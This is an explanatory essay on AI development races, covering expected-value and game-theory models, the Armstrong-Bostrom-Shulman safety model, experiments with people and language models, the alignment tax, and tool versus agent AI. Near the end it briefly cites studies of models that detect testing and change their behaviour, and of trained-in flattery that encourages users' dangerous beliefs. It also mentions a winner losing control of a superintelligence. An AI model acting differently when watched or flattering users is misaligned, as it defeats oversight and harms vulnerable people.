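# AI races and the assumption that one particular project will build the AI

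## What does it mean to assume that one particular project will build the AI?

An AI race is a contest in which several projects each gain from finishing an advanced artificial intelligence before the others do. A project is any organised effort to build one particular system, whether by a company, a government or a small group of people. Much of the writing about such systems covers a single project's design, its aims, and what would follow once its system went live, and tends to leave out the other projects. But one of the others may finish first, and even if none does, their presence may change what the winner builds.

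Suppose three projects, A, B and C, are each trying to build the AI. A is a research charity that wants its system to act on the considered wishes of humanity as a whole, and it has spent years on a design that it hopes to prove safe. B is a company whose system will do whatever paying customers ask, within the law. C is a government laboratory whose system will serve the state. At a public meeting, a supporter of A says, "When A's system is running, it will end most disease, and nobody will need to worry about C. So give A your money."

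That "when" can carry three different meanings.

The assumption may be a prediction that a particular project will build the AI first. This becomes less likely as capable rivals multiply or raise more money. If another project is already far ahead, the prediction is probably wrong.

The assumption may be a condition, as in "If project A builds the AI first, most disease will end." Rival projects B and C can be far ahead without making that sentence false, but their lead makes it matter less, because A will probably not be first. They can make it false only indirectly, for instance if A hurries to keep up and drops the safety work that the good outcome depended on.

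The assumption may also be a causal claim that the donors' money will make project A first, or at least make that more likely. The value of the gift then depends on how much it raises A's chances and which rival's chances fall as a result. It also depends on how rivals respond. If a rival, C, hears of the gift and doubles its own budget, the gift may only speed up the race.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds them in nearly all of it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) define AGI a little more strictly, as matching the most competent humans. They think superintelligence may follow soon afterwards, because AI systems can help to build better ones. A lead, the number of months by which one project is ahead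 of another, might therefore matter much more here than in an ordinary product launch. Alignment means making an AI pursue what its developers or users intend. Even if everybody solved alignment, it would matter who won, because B's system would still serve B's customers and C's would still serve C's state.

Critics and supporters alike easily shift between the three readings. For example, in 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the main thinker at a small charity called the Singularity Institute, wanted to build Friendly AI, an AI that would stay good for humanity however much it improved itself. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the comments under Yudkowsky (2008), *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Legg thought that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI. The institute was also one small group among many, attempting a harder version of the problem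 with fewer of the available methods. Legg concluded that it would probably not be first, and that its work would therefore probably not affect humanity's future.

Most of that is a reasonable prediction, but the last step is a causal claim that doesn't follow from it. A group that raises its chance of winning from two percent to three may still do a great deal of good, if enough depends on who wins. It may also make a difference without winning. A later commenter, Kingreaper, pointed out that if one group finishes the safety theory while another finishes the AI, somebody may be able to combine them.

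Other researchers told Yudkowsky that if he delayed in order to work on safety, projects that cared nothing for it would get there before him. He admits in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that he used to say the same. He replied that a project can be the best of all the candidates and still kill everyone. This challenges the claim that if project A is first, things go well. Whether that claim is true depends on the system A actually builds, not on how A compares with project C.

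### Expected value, and what rivals do in return

Expected value is the standard way of putting such considerations on one scale. It is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose A's supporter gives a world with A's system a value of 100, one with B's system 60 and one with C's system 20, and puts the three projects' chances of finishing first at 20, 30 and 50 percent. The expected value is then 20 + 18 + 10, or 48, whereas the speech at the meeting was about the world with A's system, which has a value of 100.

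A gift that raises A's chance by two percentage points adds 1.6 units if those points come from C, but only 0.8 if they come from B. This is the causal claim in numbers, and it looks modest compared with the speech. But if the units stand for the fate of billions of people, the gift may still be the best one available.

By skipping some of its testing, A could raise its chance of winning from 20 to 25 percent at C's expense, but its own system would be worse. If the value of a win by A falls from 100 to 90, the total rises to 49.5 and the shortcut is worth taking. If it falls to 80, the total drops to 47 and the shortcut is a mistake. The break-even point is 84. The decision therefore depends on how much harm A thinks its corner-cutting will do, and A's desire to win could bias that estimate. Carl Shulman, who wrote some of the first formal work on AI races, made this point in the same thread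 under Yudkowsky's post. He granted that there is nothing wrong in principle with cutting precautions to beat a more reckless rival, but he thought the reasoning goes wrong when people apply it with a bias.

The calculations above assume that everyone else's behaviour stays fixed, but real rivals react. Game theory studies choices that depend on other people's choices. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one for each player, where no player can do better by changing only their own. An equilibrium need not be good for any of the players.

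Suppose A and B each choose whether to slow down for safety or to rush. Here are A's payoffs in two games, where higher numbers are better. B's payoffs are symmetric.

| What the two projects do | A's payoff, prisoner's dilemma | A's payoff, coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 4 |
| A rushes, B slows down | 4 | 3 |
| Both rush | 1 | 1 |
| A slows down, B rushes | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by rushing whatever B does. If B slows down, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by slowing down; if B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and 0 by slowing down. The same is true for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to rush and get 1, although both would get 3 if they both slowed down. The coordination game only swaps the 3 and the 4, so each player does best by matching the other. It therefore has two equilibria: both slow down and get 4, or both rush and get 1. The players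 can end up in the worse one purely because neither trusts the other.

In the coordination game, a credible promise by B to slow down is enough, because A will slow down too once it believes B. In the prisoner's dilemma, believing that B will slow down gives A a reason to rush, so only something that punishes rushing or makes it impossible will help.

Commentators often confuse the two games. In September 2026, after the heads of the leading American AI companies had called for slower development, Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, described the companies as seeing a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. But a wish for assurance fits both games, because players in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome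 a deal that bound both sides. To tell the games apart, an outsider would need to know what a company would do if its rival had already stopped, and can't learn that from a public statement. Some of Martin's evidence does point to a prisoner's dilemma, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars and investors reward speed.

Beliefs about danger can turn one game into the other. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) point out that an AI accident would threaten all of humanity, while the gains from being first would go mostly to the winner. This mismatch can lead sensible players to take a risk that none of them would choose for the group. But the accident would kill the winner's team too. A team that believed a rushed system would probably kill its own builders would strongly prefer slowing down together to rushing alone, which would put it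 in the coordination game. So people who disagree about which game the companies are playing partly disagree about how dangerous the companies think their work is.

### From one private team to two countries

The earliest plans involved a race against another technology. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, thought nanotechnology was the most likely thing to wipe out the human race, and wanted a self-improving AI to come first, by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He thought a true mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding, so the plan called for open-source software and a whole industry. A note added after the founding of the Singularity Institute in July 2000 explains that a self-improving AI might take fewer resources than he had thought, and that a private research team would now design it.

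In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) pictured the intelligence needed to build an AI as a line that sinks slowly as computers improve, with the current projects as a row of peaks beneath it. The project with the tallest peak builds its AI when the line reaches it. He expected safety work to take less than a tenth of the programming effort that went into the rest, so a careful team would lose little time by doing it. But in a world with enough computing power for blind evolutionary search to produce an AI, safety would take up most of the effort, and any project that "cheated" would finish before the others. He wrote that humanity might survive this with ten first-rank competitors, "but not a hundred".

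Three years later Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, asked what such an AI should do, and proposed that it act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. The essay begins by supposing that "we" find the money and the people, solve the technical problems and launch a superintelligence before anyone else launches something cruder. A writer may start from a supposition, but readers could reasonably ask how likely this one was. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, did so in *Open Source AI*. He wondered whether the institute meant to take control of the world before governments could react and before "any much better funded competitors" could build an AI. He expected democratic governments to win such a race because they had far greater resources. Yudkowsky (2008), in *What I Think, If Not Why*, still held that a small pool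 of programmers could be enough. That essay reduces the many rivals to two types of builder, researchers with shallow insights, who build an unfriendly AI in the default outcome, and careful people who understand the problem deeply, who build a Friendly AI in the hoped-for one.

Shulman and Armstrong later pictured a government launching an AI version of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, to gain a few months or years of sole access to advanced AI. (The first commenter asked whether a corporate arms race also deserved some thought, and mentioned IBM.) A forum post, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, also gave governments a decent chance of building AGI first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) then modelled the builders as interchangeable teams that differ only in a randomly drawn capability score. Unlike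 the assumption "suppose we get the funding", this model singles out no project. Its teams have no names, designs or philosophies, and all have the same chance of winning before the scores are drawn.

In late 2026 the front-runners are American and Chinese companies backed by their governments. Martin lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI as the top American firms. For China, Dir.bg's *Китай изостава в надпреварата за изкуствен интелект* (November 2026) names Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and describes considerable state support but a shortage of money. Governments also help their own side by obstructing the other. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and reviews exports of certain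 advanced chips to China case by case.

These companies may not all be racing toward the same goal. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers compete on other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. Global Times likewise describes a contest over how much a model costs to use, and a company can do very well in that contest without being close to first to AGI.

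People now make the old assumption about a country instead of a small charity. Quotations in Rendall and colleagues show all three readings of it in American politics. President Trump insists that the United States is leading China and everyone else and will continue to do so, which is a prediction. His slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" is a condition that doesn't name the winner. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. This advice makes little sense unless the programme would improve America's chance of being first.

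Rendall and colleagues respond to the prediction by noting that at most one party can win and that nothing guarantees it will be the United States. They argue that the slogan fails if the winner loses control of its superintelligence, since the AI would then be in charge. They also think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so an American crash programme could prompt it to start.

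The same problem arises in the argument over slowing down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow their AI work only by as much as their companies lead China's, because beyond that point projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead is far enough. Nobody had a clear answer. If nobody ever judges the lead sufficient, it won't lead to any slowdown, however large it grows.

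Rivals therefore raise two separate questions. The first is how competition affects the AI that the winner builds and the care taken in building it. The second is how much of an argument about A's system, including its promises and dangers, still holds when B or C may finish instead.

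## How does a race change the care with which the winner builds?

The best-known answer comes from Armstrong and colleagues, who used a short model to study how much safety a team would give up to finish first if every other team faced the same choice. Much of the later work on AI races starts from their findings.

The model has n teams. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and picks a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for every precaution. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference, since nobody switches their systems on.

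A team that drops every precaution adds one point to its score, so μ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 10, two teams will usually differ in skill by more than a point, and the weaker one can't catch up by dropping its precautions. If μ is 0.5, a team that takes no precautions beats any team that takes all of them.

Teams value their own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, they don't mind who wins, and if e is 1, they consider a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

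### How much safety each team gives up

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Since all the teams are in the same position, the researchers look for an equilibrium in which every team chooses the same safety level s.

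Imagine that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. This changes the result only if the team's capability was less than ε below that of its best rival, which happens with probability ε/μ however many rivals there are. Winning is then worth s to the team, while letting the rival win would have been worth s(1 − e), so it gains the difference, se. The cut therefore brings in εse/μ on average. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its system is now ε more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

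s = μ/(en)

or full safety if μ/(en) is above 1.

More rivals make each team less careful because each team's chance of winning shrinks, and a team that will probably lose has little reason to worry about how dangerous its own system would be. The gain from cutting corners doesn't grow with the number of teams.

If each team knows its own capability, x, but nobody else's, a strong team chooses more safety than a weak one, because it will probably win anyway and so has more to lose by being careless. If every team sets its safety at a fixed fraction k of its capability, the scores are (1 − k)x, and a team that gives up ε of safety overtakes rivals up to ε/(1 − k) more capable than itself. Setting the gain equal to the loss, as before, gives k = 1/(en − e + 1), so s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, this is x/n.

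If all the capabilities are public, only the top two teams matter. Suppose the leader has a capability advantage of Δ and chooses a safety level of s. To win, the second team would have to set its safety more than Δ below the leader's, so its expected payoff would be slightly less than s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e), where e is the share of the payoff a team loses when a rival wins safely instead. It prefers to lose as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, so the leader can set its safety as high as Δ/e and still win, but a leader with a narrow advantage has to be reckless to stay ahead.

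Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall probability of disaster. If μ is too small for any team to reach full safety, this probability is 1 − μ/(en) with no information, 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) with private information, and 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) with public information. Here are the results for e = 1, including cases where some teams reach full safety.

| Teams and importance of skill | No information | Private information | Public information |
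|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The comparisons between the cells are more useful than the percentages, which are not forecasts because nobody knows the value of μ for AI or has a scale for measuring it.

### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, has to choose one level of safety for every situation. Once the teams can see each other's capabilities, those in a close race cut their precautions below that level. A team with a huge lead can't make up for this, because it can't be more than fully safe. For example, when μ = 2, two teams without any information take every precaution. With public information, the average gap between their capabilities is two thirds of a point, many gaps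 are much smaller, and the risk of disaster is 42 percent.

The effect is largest in races that would otherwise be fairly safe. With μ = 1, going from two ignorant teams to five raises the risk by 30 percentage points, while telling the five teams everything adds only another three. So in this model, adding teams raises the risk much more than informing them does, at least when skill matters little.

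Private information usually does less harm than public information. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which quickly becomes rare as μ grows. With public information, the danger arises when the two leading teams are closely matched, which can happen at any level of capability. Private information can do more harm when both μ and enmity are low. For two teams with μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 56 percent with private information, 42 percent with public information and zero with no information.

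Private information also produces the one case where extra teams reduce the risk. When e = 0.5 and μ = 5, so that skill matters a great deal, the risk of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and only 1.3 percent with five, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak enough to gamble on safety. If capabilities are public, going from two teams to five raises the risk from about 10 percent to 22 percent, because the top two teams are more likely to be close in capability when there are five.

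Armstrong and colleagues suggested that developers might share more of what they know when skill and enmity are both low, and keep it to themselves otherwise. But they acknowledged that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that agreements need. They were more confident about merging teams and reducing enmity.

### Cutting corners doesn't change who wins

In the model, the most capable team wins under all three assumptions about information, just as it would if every team took every precaution. Teams that know nothing about capabilities all choose the same safety level s, which lowers every score equally and doesn't change their order. Teams that know only their own capability choose more safety the stronger they are, but their safety rises more slowly than their capability, so the strongest still has the highest score. When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety just enough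 to stay in front.

Before anyone knows the teams' capabilities, each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes in its restatement of the model. With two ignorant teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each team wins half the time and the winner's system works half the time, so each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both teams were fully safe, it would be 0.5. The race therefore halves each team's expected payoff without making either more likely to win.

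Suppose project A plans to skip tests to raise its chance of winning from 20 to 25 percent. If its rivals B and C respond by skipping tests too, A may end up with the same 20 percent chance as before and a worse system.

The result depends on the teams being alike. If one team minded losing more than the others did, it would take fewer precautions and win more often than its skill warranted. The race would then make every team less careful and also favour the least careful one. Armstrong and colleagues mention unequal enmities only as a possible refinement.

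The paper also leaves enmities above 1 for later work. A team with e = 2 would rather see a disaster than a rival's success. The formula still works for ignorant teams, and two of them with e = 2 and μ = 1 would choose a safety of 25 percent. But a losing team that hoped for a disaster would also have a reason to sabotage the winner's precautions, and the model doesn't include sabotage.

Another assumption is that safety only slows a team down. Some precautions probably do, such as waiting for a long set of tests to finish. Others may help a company build a product that works and customers trust, and the model would then exaggerate the temptation to skip them.

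### What changes when rivals can watch and respond

In the 2013 model each team makes one choice and then the race is over. Early economic models of patent races also had each firm decide just once, in their case how much to invest in research. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) traces these models to Loury (1979), Lee and Wilde (1980), and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980). From 1983 other economists let firms observe each other's progress and react, so they could study firms that leapfrog the leader and laggards that become discouraged. A race with discouraged laggards could be safer than the 2013 model suggests, because a leader whose rivals have given up can take its time. But none of these patent-race models included a disaster that could strike every firm.

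Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research progresses at a steady rate that neither controls. Whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of the safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. If this risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting restraint isn't. At intermediate levels either can happen, depending on what the firms expect of each other. If the risk is high, restraint is an equilibrium but racing at full speed isn't.

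They then suppose that a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until some time after they are developed. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival notices, and makes restraint harder to sustain. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, also finds that restraint depends on how quickly each firm sees what the other does, and on how sure each is that the other is rational.

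Transparency therefore helps in these models, although it did harm in the 2013 one. The results are compatible, because a team that chooses only once can use information about its rivals only to decide how much risk to take. Firms that choose repeatedly can also use it to punish a rival that speeds up, and the prospect of punishment can keep both of them slow. AI companies release new systems and revise their plans many times, so the repeated version seems closer to their situation. It may fit less well at the end of the race, because a team that expects its next system to finish the race need not fear retaliation.

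*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) shows that even a very large danger can fail to deter a player from deploying AGI. In its model, two players each decide whether to deploy AGI or let the other do it. Deploying costs I. With probability π the AGI is aligned and its owner gains V; otherwise there is a catastrophe and each player loses D. In the extreme case where the loser gets nothing from an aligned AGI, leading is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I and following is worth −(1 − π)D. The catastrophe term is the same in both, so a player prefers to lead whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is.

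If π is one half and I is 10, each player will rush to deploy once V passes 20. But deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above 120 if D is 100, or above 1,020 if D is 1,000. Tan calls the gap between the threshold for rushing and the threshold for positive expected value the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse. It also widens when a player believes its own AGI is safer than its rival's. If D is 100 and a player thinks its own AGI has a 50 percent chance of being aligned and its rival's has a 40 percent chance, its threshold for rushing falls from 20 to zero.

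The algebra is right, but the cancellation relies on a strong assumption. The follower faces the same probability of catastrophe as the leader, which means that the rival will deploy just as soon and just as carelessly if this player holds back. Waiting is then useless by construction. In Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm that pauses can lower the danger, because its rival also has profits to lose and may pause too. Tan accepts that the size of the danger can deter players from starting a race, and applies the cancellation to a race already under way. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a player near the finish still has any influence on what its rival does. (*Cooperating against Catastrophe* is only one of several recent attempts to find out when restraint can last: *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) puts numbers on the separate pressures that lead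 firms to race, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) asks whether self-interest could bring states to a moratorium.)

### Short races and long ones

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) divides the race into many rounds. In each round a developer plays Safe, which costs a little money and moves it one step forward, or Unsafe, which is free and moves it v steps, where v is more than 1. Each round brings in some income, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A developer that always plays Unsafe loses everything with probability p, and one that plays Unsafe half the time runs half that risk. Developers copy peers who are earning more instead of working out an equilibrium, and the paper calculates which strategies spread.

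When the finish is near, the prize matters far more than the income earned before it. Two Unsafe developers finish v times as fast as two Safe ones, so they earn v times as much per round if they avoid a setback. Both are better off playing Safe only if p, the chance of a setback from playing Unsafe, is above 1 − 1/v, which is 33 percent when v = 1.5.

Safe play spreads only at a much higher risk, when p is above 1 − 1/(3v), or 78 percent. A Safe developer gets half the prize against another Safe one and nothing against an Unsafe one. An Unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a Safe rival and half against another Unsafe one. Summed over both kinds of rival, that is three times what a Safe developer gets, before allowing for speed and risk. Between 33 and 78 percent, the developers would all do better with Safe play, but Unsafe play spreads. With five developers, the top of this range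 rises to 94 percent, because a larger group is more likely to contain somebody reckless, who then wins.

Starting Safe and then copying a rival's last move doesn't help in a short race, because an Unsafe rival gains a large enough head start to win the prize before the developer reacts. The same strategy works well in a long race, where most of the money comes from the rounds themselves. Buyers may also discover that a developer has been cutting corners and refuse its product for that round, so safety has a financial benefit as well as a cost.

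Han and colleagues even find that developers can be too cautious in long races. With the income and costs used in most of their examples, and no chance of detection, developers who copy each other stay Safe once p is above 25 percent, although Unsafe play would earn them more until p reaches 50 percent. The researchers conclude that policy should sometimes encourage risk-taking. But they measure social welfare as the developers' average payoff, and their model includes no harm to anyone outside the race. They also test a version in which a setback costs the Safe rival some or all of its payoff. In short races the thresholds stay the same, because a developer that has lost a short race has almost nothing left to lose. A disaster that killed bystanders would change the value of p above which Safe play is better for everyone.

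All of this assumes that every developer is equally likely to meet and copy every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places the same game on networks. A regular grid, where each developer has four neighbours, made almost no difference. Unsafe play became much rarer on networks where a few developers have very many connections and most have few. The paper suggests that regulators could therefore concentrate on a well-connected minority. But the simulated populations had at least a hundred members, so it's unclear how far the results apply to a race among a handful of leading companies.

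### People in an AI race

Unlike these models, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) shows how real people behave. Participants were recruited online and matched in pairs, with 172 pairs in the main analysis. Each person played a company in a technology race. A Safe move advanced the company 1 step and an Unsafe move 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in every round, earning 2.4 units instead of 1 against a Safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

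Only players who won or tied risked a setback, which could wipe out everything they had earned in the race. Their risk was the share of their moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The researchers registered their main predictions in advance. They expected people to play Safe more often with a maximum of 90 percent than with 60 percent, and a person's general attitude to risk to predict Unsafe play. The results supported neither prediction. From the second round on, people in both groups chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, and their choices in a separate gambling task did not usefully predict how they would race.

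One reason may be that a player could win by taking only a little risk. In a nine-round game against an opponent who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move puts a player half a step ahead at the end, which wins the whole prize. The risk of a setback is then a ninth of the maximum, or about 7 percent in one group and 10 percent in the other. Players who noticed this had little reason to care which group they were in.

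The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results. Its members played Unsafe 64 percent of the time, more often than the other groups, and the difference from each group was statistically significant in a simple comparison. But it was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for personal characteristics and the course of the game. The groups also differed in other ways. About 69 percent of the people in the 10 percent group were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group.

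The findings that gave the paper its title come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they had not committed to testing. The clearest pattern was that people tended to play Unsafe after their opponent had just done so. In one regression, the odds of Unsafe play were more than twice as high in that situation. Even this pattern is somewhat uncertain, because another regression, which allows each pair to have its own general tendency towards Unsafe play, gives a weaker association that just misses statistical significance.

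The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often after a round in which both players had moved Safe, but this was only barely significant, and only in the analysis that also included each player's first move. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play Unsafe. Cause and effect are hard to separate because Unsafe moves put players ahead.

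The experiment also differs from the 2013 model in who a setback harms. In the experiment, it hurt only the player who had taken the risk. In the model, a disaster ruins everyone, so a reckless winner could ruin people who were careful. Because participants risked only a few pounds of their own, the experiment can't show how people behave when their haste endangers others. They might take more care out of concern for the other player, or less because someone else would share the loss. The experiment does suggest that people may match a rival's recklessness even when they would bear the loss themselves.

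### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game, each against itself. Over the first five rounds, the human players had chosen Unsafe 56 percent of the time. GPT-5.4-nano came close to that, at 54 percent. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent and GPT-5-nano 17 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose it 83 percent of the time.

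The models also responded very differently to the maximum risk of a setback. The table gives the share of Unsafe moves for five of them, rounded to whole percentages, with the human figures for comparison.

| Player | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (from round 2) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
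| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Claude Opus 5 went further than any of these, playing Unsafe on nearly every move when the maximum was 10 percent and on almost none when it was 90 percent. People's play varied much more. When the researchers sorted all the games into eleven typical patterns, they found human games in every pattern, while nearly all of the two Claude models' games fell into just two.

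The low figures don't show that the models have a careful character, because adding a sentence about the company's executive could change a model's behaviour almost completely. Moving from the most cautious description to the most daring raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It's also uncertain how well the models followed the game. The researchers tested this most thoroughly on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The larger models may well do better at this.

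Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, which could help test the prediction that crowded races are more dangerous. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe on 16, 27 and 22 percent of moves respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano on 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model played Unsafe steadily more often as the number of players rose. But adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, and each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races, so these figures are weak evidence for or against the prediction.

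## Which proposed AI designs survive competition?

The models of AI races treat safety as an amount that each team chooses. Real developers also choose between designs, and some designs that researchers proposed as safer never became products.

An AI design can fail at several stages, and only some of the failures have to do with rivals. Somebody first proposes the design and argues that it would be safer than the usual way of building AI. Funders then decide whether to pay for it, usually before anyone knows if it works. If it does work, customers decide whether to buy the result, and other developers copy whatever seems to be making money. Developers also tend to copy features with visible benefits. Nobody sees the accidents that a precaution prevents, so competitors may not realise that it was worth having.

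### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the disadvantage a builder takes on by choosing a safer design over the best design that ignores safety. It can be a delay, a need for extra money or computing power, or worse performance in the finished system. Builders can often trade one for another. A company facing a six-month delay might shorten it by hiring more people, or release a weaker system on the original date.

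Suppose project A needs 24 months to build its AI with an ordinary design, and a safer design takes 25 percent longer, so that A finishes in month 30. If its nearest rival, B, is seven months behind, B finishes in month 31 and A still comes first. If B is three months behind, it finishes in month 27 and wins. In general, a project that needs T months for the ordinary design and has a lead of L months stays ahead if the safer design adds less than a fraction L/T to that time. With a three-month lead, A stays ahead if the delay is less than 12.5 percent.

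The outcome depends on the difference between the two projects' taxes. If the safer design delayed B by six months too, B would finish in month 33 and A would win again. The outcome also depends on when the extra work starts. If the safety work slows only the last eight months of A's project by 25 percent, it adds two months, and A beats even the closer rival. Competition therefore favours precautions that developers can add to a nearly finished system over designs they must adopt from the beginning.

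The tax can also be negative, because buyers pay for reliability. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that most companies would choose a technique that gave them both safety and capability, because it would help them commercially. The host, Rob Wiblin, added that this depends on the cost.

Which designs survive also depends on what buyers notice. Developers train their models partly on people's ratings of answers, which makes the models more helpful but can also teach them to flatter. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) cites evidence that such flattery can harm vulnerable users by encouraging dangerous beliefs. It also cites studies of models that detect when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour, so a customer's own trial may miss the worst problems. Competition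 therefore gives developers a much stronger reason to remove faults that customers notice and dislike than faults that customers enjoy or can't detect.

### A theory that nobody finished

Nobody can say how much of a competitive disadvantage Yudkowsky's Friendly AI would have had, because nobody completed the theory it needed. His institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told supporters in 2020 that the research programme it began in 2017 had largely failed.

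Bengio points to a technical obstacle to proving that an AI is completely safe. The proof needs a formula that gives 1 if a harmful event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and he thinks it is essentially impossible to write one for matters that involve people and society. A project without rivals would face the same obstacle, but competition leaves less time to overcome it.

Shane Legg, who doubted in 2008 that Yudkowsky's institute would finish in time, helped write Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025). He and his colleagues accept that some approaches could provide stronger theoretical guarantees, but doubt that these will be ready in time. They find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they concentrate on precautions that developers can quickly add to existing training methods. The expected deadline thus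 influences which safety research gets done, long before customers can choose between AI systems.

### Tools and agents

A simpler proposal was to build an AI that only answers questions. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested this in 2011 and called it tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and shows the user the best one. A tool works out which action would best achieve some aim and displays the result, whereas an agent also carries out the action. In most software, programmers can separate choosing an action from carrying it out, so Karnofsky thought they could leave out the second step and still have something extraordinarily useful and much safer.

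Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition makes human supervision of AI decisions unstable, partly because people are slow. If a human supervisor takes up half the time of each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the firm's speed. A rival without a supervisor will beat it. As the software improves, the supervisor may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves. From about 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided the games.

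Branwen also argues that acting helps a system learn. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to think about a question or which experiment to run next can often learn more with fewer resources. The best agent must also be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions.

That last argument compares the best systems anyone could build, and it assumes that the agent has learned when to hold back. It doesn't settle whether a company should spend its next billion dollars on making a system act or on making it predict. Language models first learn to predict text and later go through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for results. Bengio says the first stage works better and is easier. So even if companies sell agents, much of the agents' ability may come from training that involves no action.

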